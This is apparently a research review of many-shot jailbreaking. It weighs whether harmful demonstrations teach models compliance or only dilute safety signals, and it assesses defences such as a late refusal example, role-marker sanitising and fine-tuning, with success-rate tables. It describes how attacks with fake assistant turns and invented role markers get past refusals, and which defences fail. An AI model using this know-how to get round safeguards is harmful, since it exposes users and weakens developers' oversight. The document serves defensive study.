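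The last column best separates the two explanations. In Llama-3.1-70B, meaningless pairs were nearly as effective as harmful ones, while both had little effect on the smaller Llama models. At least part of the 70B model's greater vulnerability must therefore have a cause other than learning compliance. In Qwen2.5-7B, harmful pairs were far more effective than meaningless ones of the same format and about the same length. Content clearly mattered in that model, but it was the smallest of the three Qwen models in the table.

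These sharp rises may also depend on how close the prompt comes to the model's maximum context length. Kim and colleagues found that vulnerability often returned near that limit. The even smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B reached an attack success rate of about 40% at around 32,000 tokens, roughly its limit. Qwen2.5-7B, which has a longer context window, complied with only 2% of requests at that length under the ordinary instruction. Comparing models at the same prompt length can therefore mean comparing one near its limit with one well below it.

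### Following a rule that is false

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, studied a related problem without harmful requests. They tested whether models follow demonstrations of a false rule when a question asks for the real answer. A prompt might contain several problems solved with a mistaken law of physics, along with a hint that this law is someone's personal theory. The benchmark has 3,500 such prompts in seven subjects, including mathematics, biology and history.

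Li and colleagues counted how often a model gave the real answer and how often it gave the one that followed from the false rule. Their main measure, the reality rate, is the share of real answers among these two kinds, so unrelated mistakes don't affect it. In base models from the Qwen3 family, which had not yet had chat or safety training, the results were:

| Model | Score on ordinary in-context learning | Reality rate |
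|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.3% | 24.1% |

The larger model was much better at learning from examples and slightly more likely to follow misleading ones. Because these are base models, differences in safety training can't explain the trend. Simple dilution isn't a good explanation either, because it could weaken the model's understanding of the question but wouldn't produce the particular wrong answer that follows from the false rule.

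The demonstrations had a larger effect than a direct statement of the false theory. Removing them raised the reality rate by 30 percentage points on average, compared with 8 points for removing the statement and 44 for removing both. Removing the demonstrations also shortened the prompt, so this test alone doesn't control for length.

The reality rate falls by only 3.5 points with size, although ordinary in-context learning improves by 27 points, possibly because larger models also know more facts, which should help them resist a false rule. Similarly, larger models could learn compliance from a jailbreak more readily but also recognise harmful requests more reliably. The overall success rate could then rise or fall with size, as it does in the open models above, even if larger models always learned more from the demonstrations.

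Li and colleagues also changed in-context learning without changing a model's size, using two existing training methods that teach models to rely more on examples. These methods improved performance on conventional few-shot tasks but lowered accuracy on the misleading prompts by up to 15 percentage points. This is better evidence for a connection than the size trend, because larger models differ from smaller ones in many other ways.

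The connection isn't inevitable, though. Li and colleagues' training method includes some examples whose rule applies to the question and others whose rule doesn't, and it improved both ordinary in-context learning and resistance to false rules. Evidently, a model can learn to infer a rule from demonstrations without always following it.

Current commercial and open models remain vulnerable. Reality rates across the six models tested ranged from 14% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 55% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These models come from different developers and differ in much more than size, so the ranking is weak evidence about the effect of size.

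### What the neurons add

Li and colleagues searched one model, Qwen3-4B, for neurons that push it towards the false rule's answer. They looked in the later layers' multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token position separately after attention has brought in information from other positions. They selected neurons that became more active when the prompt contained demonstrations and that directly favoured the false answer. The highest-ranked neurons were concentrated in the last three of the model's 36 layers.

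To test whether these neurons affected the answer, the researchers kept the demonstrations in the prompt but reset the neurons to the activity they had without demonstrations. On 209 theories that had played no part in the selection, this moved the model towards the real answer. The change in the score for the real answer relative to the false one was:

| Neurons reset | Shift towards the real answer |
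|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0.024 |
| Top 20 | 0.047 |
| Top 50 | 0.069 |

Resetting similar random neurons had almost no effect, so the selected neurons seem to carry part of the demonstrations' influence. However, a small shift in the score doesn't necessarily change the model's answer. The diminishing effect per neuron suggests that the influence is only partly concentrated in the highest-ranked neurons.

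This experiment doesn't identify function-vector heads. MLP neurons can't retrieve information from earlier positions, so attention heads must have brought in the information from the demonstrations. These may have been function-vector heads or heads that copy details from individual demonstrations. The intervention used only one size of model, so it can't explain why larger models follow misleading demonstrations more often.

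### Larger models may need more safety training

Safety training could also explain any greater vulnerability in larger models. Arora and colleagues trained small artificial models, then fine-tuned them on one source of sequences as a stand-in for safety training. Larger models needed more of this fine-tuning to shift their prior. The models that could learn the task in context had 3 to 16 layers, or about 22 to 114 million parameters.

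The prior shifted abruptly once a model had received enough fine-tuning. After the same amount of fine-tuning, a smaller model might therefore give the unwanted sources little prior weight while a larger one still gives them substantial weight. Larger models also took longer to lose their ability to reproduce those sources.

If the same is true of chat models, a developer who gives every size the same amount of safety training will leave the larger ones easier to jailbreak. That would affect how many demonstrations an attacker needs, but a difference in the prior alone wouldn't make larger models learn more from each demonstration. So it can't fully explain the larger exponents in the Claude 2.0 family, unless the shape of the power law makes a difference in starting point look like a difference in learning speed.

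The artificial models were tiny, and their unwanted behaviour was predicting certain patterns of symbols. Real developers may also train their larger models more thoroughly, which would fit the lower starting rates in the larger Qwen3-VL models.

### How much the size trend supports the account

The case for the in-context-learning account is that one improvement could explain two observations. Anil and colleagues report that larger models learn many tasks faster in context, and that the larger Claude 2.0 models also learned harmful behaviour faster. If both kinds of learning depend on the same components, making those components more effective should speed up both. Simple dilution predicts neither observation, because longer prompts don't teach a model to answer trivia questions.

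But almost every ability improves with size. Larger models have more knowledge, follow instructions better and predict text in a particular style more accurately. So the fact that two abilities improve together across five models is only weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

The toy model of an averaging attention head doesn't predict the trend either, since its exponent is the same at every model size. Attention left on the start token could make the exponent vary, but the account doesn't require this, so it would fit the larger exponents only with an added assumption.

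Larger models could also make better use of the context without relying on function-vector heads. They might be better at using each demonstration separately or at identifying which earlier answers are relevant. Yin and Steinhardt's evidence that larger models rely more on function-vector heads comes only from harmless tasks and fairly small models.

Dilution could also vary with size. In the refusal-margin formula, the margin under pure dilution is $ws/(n+w)$, where $w$ is the total weight on safety-relevant tokens, $s$ is their push towards refusal and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. If the model complies once the margin falls to a threshold $\theta$, the attacker needs

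$$n = w\left(\frac{s}{\theta} - 1\right)$$

With $s = 1$ and $\theta = 0.2$, this is $4w$. A small model with $w = 20$ would comply at 80 demonstrations and a large one with $w = 5$ at 20, even if neither learned anything from them.

The larger model's curve would also be steeper over part of the range. On a log-log plot, the slope of the margin is $-n/(n+w)$, which at 20 demonstrations is −0.5 for the small model and −0.8 for the large one. If the harmful answer's negative log-probability followed the margin, the larger model would have a larger exponent, as in the Claude 2.0 family.

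There is no particular reason to expect $w$ to fall with size. Larger models might be better at finding the harmful request among irrelevant text, in which case dilution would affect them less. The guard models in *LongGuard* offer only rough evidence on this, because they differ in more than size. As Chen, Wu and Hu lengthened the neutral text around a harmful passage, detection fell by 15 percentage points in a 20-billion-parameter guard and by 86 in a 7-billion-parameter one. But the loss ranged from 39 to 66 points among guards with 8 billion parameters, so training and architecture evidently matter a great deal.

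Comparisons between chat models are also hard to interpret because the models are trained differently. Dai and Patel found that preference optimization changed how OLMo responded to harmless demonstrations, even though the model's size stayed the same. If developers adapt this stage to each model, differences between model sizes could reflect training as well as size.

The Claude 2.0 result modestly favours the idea that models learn something from harmful demonstrations. The misleading-demonstration study supports that idea more directly, because its models' answers depended on the demonstrated rule. Neither result shows that this learning produces a compact task representation. Llama-3.1-70B is a clear example of a larger model that is more vulnerable even when the added text demonstrates nothing.

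### An experiment across sizes

A better test would use at least four or five sizes of one open model family, with the same architecture and training data. Researchers would give the base models the same kind of safety training in two sets. In the first, every size would receive the same amount of training. In the second, training would continue until every size refused equally often without demonstrations, so unequal initial refusal couldn't explain any difference in learning speed.

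Each model would then answer the same harmful requests after harmful demonstrations, harmless demonstrations, or neutral text that uses the same chat format but contains no requests or helpful answers. The contexts should have the same number of turns and tokens per turn, and stay well below the smallest model's context limit. Arora and colleagues discarded the last 10% of the context window in their tests of real models because many models deteriorated there.

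Imagine the following compliance rates after 100 turns:

| Model | Neutral text | Harmful demonstrations | Difference in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 50% | × 4 |
| Large | 50% | 80% | × 4 |

The attack succeeds more often against the large model, but the harmful content multiplies the odds of compliance by four in both models. All of the large model's additional vulnerability also appears with neutral text. Without the neutral condition, researchers could easily mistake this additional vulnerability for faster learning.

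The researchers would repeat the comparison at many prompt lengths and fit a separate curve, with its own floor, to each request. They would score only the start of each answer, since larger models may be better at imitating the style of long answers. They would also have the same models learn several harmless tasks, to see whether the speeds of harmful and harmless learning change together.

Ablating heads at each model size would then test where the learning takes place. Researchers could rank the heads on one group of harmless tasks, then disable enough of the top-ranked heads to remove, say, half of the benefit of examples on another group, with random heads as a control. Disabling the same number of heads in every model would be unfair, because larger models have more heads and may spread a task over more of them.

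The explanations predict different patterns as the models get larger:

| Cause of the size trend | Effect of neutral text | Extra effect of harmful demonstrations | After disabling function-vector heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger task representations | About the same | Grows | Most of the growth disappears |
| Better use of context by other components | About the same | Grows | Most of the growth remains |
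| Stronger dilution | Grows | About the same | Little change in the trend |
| Less effective safety training | About the same | About the same, from a different starting level | Little change in the trend |

The harmless demonstrations would help show whether larger models become better at learning a general tendency to answer or only at learning to comply with harmful requests.

Dilution and learning could also both contribute, if neutral text became more effective in larger models and harmful demonstrations gained an additional advantage over it. The ablations would then show how much of that additional advantage depends on function-vector heads.

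## What do defences reveal about the mechanism?

A defence that changes one feature of a many-shot prompt also works as an experiment. It can't show which attention heads matter, but researchers can run it on commercial models whose internals they can't inspect. Unfortunately, the in-context-learning account and passive dilution often predict similar results:

| Defence | If demonstrations teach compliance | If length dilutes safety signals |
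|---|---|---|
| A few refusals at the start | Small effect, because there are far more harmful demonstrations | Small effect, because later text dilutes the refusals too |
| A refusal near the answer | Larger effect, if later examples count for more | Larger effect, if nearby text gets more attention |
| A plain warning near the answer | Some effect, if an instruction can strengthen refusal | Large effect, because it adds a fresh safety signal |
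| Training on many-shot prompts | Protects against harmful demonstrations, but not necessarily against long neutral text | Should protect against both |

### Twenty refusals and two warnings

Anil and colleagues tested two changes to the prompt on Claude 2.0. One put 20 other harmful questions before the attack, each followed by a refusal Claude 2.0 had given. The other added a paragraph before the attack warning that the next question might be a trick, and a short reminder after the attack to answer only if doing so didn't conflict with the model's principles.

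The refusals cut the success rate of 205 harmful demonstrations only from 61% to 54%, while the warnings cut it to 2%. The main text reports these results for the deception category, but the appendix describes 256 questions from all the categories. The appendix is probably right, because 61% is closer to the four-category average in the earlier experiment (59%) than to the rate for deception alone (73%).

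The weak effect of the refusals is roughly what we would expect if each one cancelled one harmful demonstration, leaving 185. Interpolating between Claude 2.0's average success rates at 128 and 205 demonstrations gives about 56% at 185, three points lower than at 205. The observed drop was seven points, but with 256 questions each rate has a margin of error of about six points.

Shorter attacks are a stricter test of the counting explanation, because 20 refusals should then cancel most or all of the harmful demonstrations. Anil and colleagues report only a minor reduction in attack success at every length they tried. Early refusals may therefore count for less than the harmful examples that follow them, although the shortest attacks rarely worked even without the refusals, so there was little success to reduce.

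Safe examples can even weaken a defence. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a few safe examples to two kinds of safety instruction and tested them against six short jailbreaks. The examples raised the rate of safe responses by up to 4.5% when the instruction gave the model the role of a safe assistant, but lowered it by up to 21.2% when the instruction described the task as producing safe responses.

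Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to dilution. An instruction of length $L_0$ followed by examples of length $L_F$ gets roughly $L_0/(L_0+L_F)$ of the attention, so 200 tokens of examples would leave a 50-token instruction with a fifth. But the same formula applies to the role instruction, which the examples made more effective, so length alone can't explain both results. For the role instruction, they suggest that the examples raise the probability the model assigns to playing a safe assistant.

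The warnings in Anil and colleagues' experiment demonstrated no behaviour at all, yet they nearly stopped an attack with 205 demonstrations. This rules out the idea that enough demonstrations make compliance irresistible. It doesn't favour dilution, however, as the refusal-margin formula shows. Let $w$ be the weight on safety-relevant text and $n$ the number of harmful demonstrations. With the values used earlier, the model refuses under pure dilution if

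$$\frac{w}{n+w} > 0.2, \quad\text{which means}\quad w > \frac{n}{4}$$

If the demonstrations instead push towards compliance with a strength of 0.25 each, the model refuses if

$$w - 0.25\,n > 0, \quad\text{which again means}\quad w > \frac{n}{4}$$

Under either explanation, $w$ has to exceed about 51 when there are 205 demonstrations. If the request contributes 20 of that, the warnings have to contribute about 31.

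Anil and colleagues never tested the two warnings separately, so the reminder at the end may have produced most of the effect. They also left any harm to ordinary use for later research, so a warning that made Claude 2.0 refuse everything would have scored just as well.

### One refusal at the end

Chen and colleagues' defence, SafeEnd, adds a single example of a refusal at the end, after the attacker's request. The example is always the same: a request for help getting past security checks, followed by a two-sentence refusal. The table gives the percentage of many-shot attacks that succeeded on two standard sets of harmful requests.

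| Model | HarmBench, before | HarmBench, after | AdvBench, before | AdvBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 4.2 | 74.8 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 3.5 | 43.5 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 4.2 | 10.2 | 4.0 |

The improvement is large in the two small open models and modest in the commercial ones, where the attack seldom worked even without the defence. Chen and colleagues label these results as using 32 demonstrations, but the HarmBench baselines for Llama and Qwen match the highest rates in a later test that used 32 to 256 demonstrations. With the defence, success rates stayed at about 4% or less throughout that range. A different defence, which inserts ten safe examples into the prompt, lowered Llama's HarmBench rate only to 55%.

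SafeEnd added few needless refusals. On two sets of harmless requests that can look suspicious, Llama's refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% and from 8.0% to 8.4%. Qwen's rose from 19.3% to 19.7% on one set and doubled from 1.6% to 3.2% on the other. Chen and colleagues do not report these rates for GPT-4o or Gemini.

The proposed explanation for SafeEnd is that it moves the request's internal state back towards the harmful region, reversing the drift that the demonstrations caused. This can't be how it works. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so an example placed after the request can't change the state at the request. It can only affect later positions, including the one where the answer begins. SafeEnd's success is therefore not evidence for the drift explanation that inspired it.

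The defence also reduced the success rate of two other attacks to 0% in all four models. These attacks use a conversation that gradually escalates or adapts to the model's replies, rather than a long list of harmful demonstrations, so a late refusal evidently does something more general than cancel a task learned from examples.

### Is recency enough?

The refusal's effect depended on its position in the prompt. On HarmBench, attacks on Llama succeeded 58.0% of the time with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it among the harmful demonstrations and 4.2% with it at the end. The prompt contained the same text each time, so prompt length can't explain the difference.

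Recency is the obvious candidate, but on its own it would have to be implausibly strong. Suppose the model adds up the examples and gives each one $r$ times the weight of the next. If the final refusal has a weight of 1, the 32 harmful demonstrations before it have a total weight of

$$r + r^2 + \dots + r^{32} \approx \frac{r}{1-r}$$

The refusal outweighs the harmful demonstrations only if $r$ is below about one half. In that case, the last five harmful demonstrations carry at least 97% of the harmful weight, so adding more should make almost no difference. But in Qwen, the success rate of undefended attacks rose from 22% to 39.5% as the number of demonstrations increased from 32 to 256.

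A milder recency effect could work if one refusal counted for much more than one harmful demonstration. With $r = 0.95$ and a refusal worth 20 demonstrations, the refusal would offset the following share of the harmful weight:

| Position of the refusal | Share of harmful weight offset | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 24% | 58.0% |
| Middle | 55% | 42.5% |
| End | 131% | 4.2% |

These values are illustrative, but they reproduce the order of the results, and the final refusal would still outweigh 256 demonstrations. Chen and colleagues propose that refusals have an unusually strong effect because safety training has taught the model to respond to many different harmful requests in much the same way, but they report no measurement of this asymmetry. Their formula adds the harmful and safe effects together, so it doesn't explain why position would matter.

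The end position is also the only one that comes after the attacker's request. The last request the model reads is then the one about security checks, which is already followed by a refusal. The model might continue from that refusal or lose track of the attacker's request, and an automated judge would count either as a successful defence.

SafeEnd is unlikely to confuse models completely, because models using it still answered ordinary questions. Llama's score on school mathematics fell only from 78.1 to 77.8, and its scores on two long-document benchmarks fell by less than half a point. Long prompts full of harmful exchanges could still be more confusing than these benchmarks. Placing the refusal just before the attacker's request would have kept it recent without this possible confusion, but Chen and colleagues didn't test that position. They also didn't try a harmless example at the end,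 which would show whether the refusal matters or any interruption would have the same effect.

### Taking away the role markers

A company that hosts a chat model can remove any markers of user and assistant turns from the text a user submits, a defence called input sanitising. The attacker then has to invent substitute markers, and the model receives the whole fake conversation as part of one user message.

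In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery tested sanitising and fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B, separately and together. They used up to 48 demonstrations from three sets of harmful questions and one set in which the assistant insults users who ask harmless questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the following percentages of responses to be appropriate:

| Demonstrations | No defence | Sanitising | Fine-tuning | Both |
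|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 56 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Insults | 4 | 27 | 100 | 99 |

Sanitising leaves nearly all the text in place and the prompt about as long, yet it stopped the attack almost completely on the harmful questions. Passive dilution doesn't predict this, because the demonstrations should take up attention whether or not the model recognises them as the assistant's turns. The result fits better with the finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated harmful answers presented as its own behaviour and mostly ignored such answers when they appeared in documents.

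Even with fake markers, Llama gave inappropriate answers in 73% of the insult cases according to Claude, or 54% according to a second judge, GPT-4. This suggests that Llama wasn't simply too weak to make sense of the unfamiliar markers, which Ackerman and Panickssery suspect was part of the explanation, because it had evidently learned something from the fake conversation. Insulting a user who asks a harmless question doesn't require overcoming its refusal of a harmful request, so one interpretation is that Llama still learned from the sanitised demonstrations, but no longer enough to override refusal.

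Sanitising may also work because removing the markers puts dozens of harmful exchanges inside the user's current message, making it look more harmful and triggering refusal more strongly. In Anil and colleagues' experiments, however, changing the labels made the attack on Claude 2.0 more effective, so sanitising isn't a dependable defence for every model.

### Training against the attack

Fine-tuning alone flattened the power-law curve on all but one set of demonstrations, whereas Anil and colleagues' training did not flatten it. When fine-tuning was combined with sanitising, the slopes were 0.005 for insults and 0.003 and 0.001 for two of the harmful sets, so further demonstrations slightly reduced the probability of a bad answer. On the remaining set the slope was still −0.013.

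Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from Anil and colleagues' result to the variety of their own training data. Half of their training attacks used made-up role markers that varied at random. Without such examples, they write, the fine-tuned model didn't generalise beyond its training set. Varied layouts could teach a model to recognise the underlying pattern rather than just reject one particular layout.

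After fine-tuning, the model could still learn from ordinary in-context examples, at least on the task tested. It saw up to 64 examples of number sequences labelled as odd or even, with no instructions, and learned the rule as well as before. Needless refusals also became less common. In long, harmless conversations, however, the judges usually preferred the original model's answers, apparently because fine-tuning had changed the model's style.

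Anil and colleagues worried that if the same circuits produce many-shot jailbreaks and ordinary in-context learning, it would be hard to remove one without damaging the other. The parity result shows that this damage is avoidable. The circuits could still be shared, because fine-tuning may have left in-context learning intact and changed only what the model does with a compliance representation. The training data also included a few number-sequence tasks specifically to preserve in-context learning.

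Intervening with vectors worked less well. Ackerman and Panickssery added vectors meant to help the model distinguish its own text from the user's. Small interventions didn't stop the jailbreak, and larger ones disrupted both the jailbreak and normal in-context processing. This might happen because the two share components, but a crude vector could also disrupt both for unrelated reasons. None of the vectors represented compliance, so the experiment didn't directly test whether harmful demonstrations build a compliance task.

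### The robustness of current models

The strongest models of 2026 resist jailbreaks much better than Claude 2.0 did, but published results rarely isolate the many-shot attack. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested combinations drawn from 67 techniques, one of which adds fake earlier turns in which the assistant complies. They counted a jailbreak as "universal" if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one area, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5, 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Another 500 combinations chosen by an expert also produced no universal jailbreak against Fable 5 or Sol.

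These tests cover whole commercial systems, in which separate filters may block a harmful request or answer. A model could learn compliance from planted turns and still appear robust because a filter catches its output. The results therefore show how well the products resist attack, but not whether the models inside them still learn from harmful demonstrations.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closer, because its jailbreak tests leave out the production safeguards. The model improved on its predecessors against both fixed prompts and attackers that adapt over several turns, including attackers that OpenAI had not used in training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol "including across longer trajectories". But the jailbreak results don't give a separate rate for many-shot prompts or show how success changes with the number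 of demonstrations, so they don't show whether training reduced the exponent or only increased the number of demonstrations an attack needs.

A model can apparently resist jailbreaks without ignoring demonstrations in general. The developers of GPT-5.6 Sol seem to have made it hard to jailbreak, but in tests by Li and colleagues it still often followed false rules from examples.

### Which defences separate the explanations

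Sanitising provides the best evidence against pure dilution, because it changes how the model processes the demonstrations but barely changes their length. The position of the refusal in Chen and colleagues' defence also rules out total length as the only explanation, though nearby safety text could still be getting more attention. Early refusals, late warnings and successful fine-tuning fit both hypotheses. None of these defences shows that a compact compliance vector exists.

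A more decisive version would insert short texts of equal length between the last demonstration and the attacker's request: a refusal of a harmful request, a refusal of a harmless one, a helpful answer to a harmless question, a warning, and neutral text. If only the refusal of a harmful request worked, it would probably be acting as a counterexample to the demonstrated behaviour. If the warning worked equally well, a general safety reminder would be enough.

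Researchers could also take a model fine-tuned to resist many-shot attacks and test it on long neutral prompts that weakened its refusal before the fine-tuning. If the model resisted harmful demonstrations but neutral text still weakened its refusal, that would suggest the training had changed how it responds to what it learns from the demonstrations. If it were equally protected against both, that would suggest it had become better at keeping track of harmful requests in long contexts, as passive dilution predicts.
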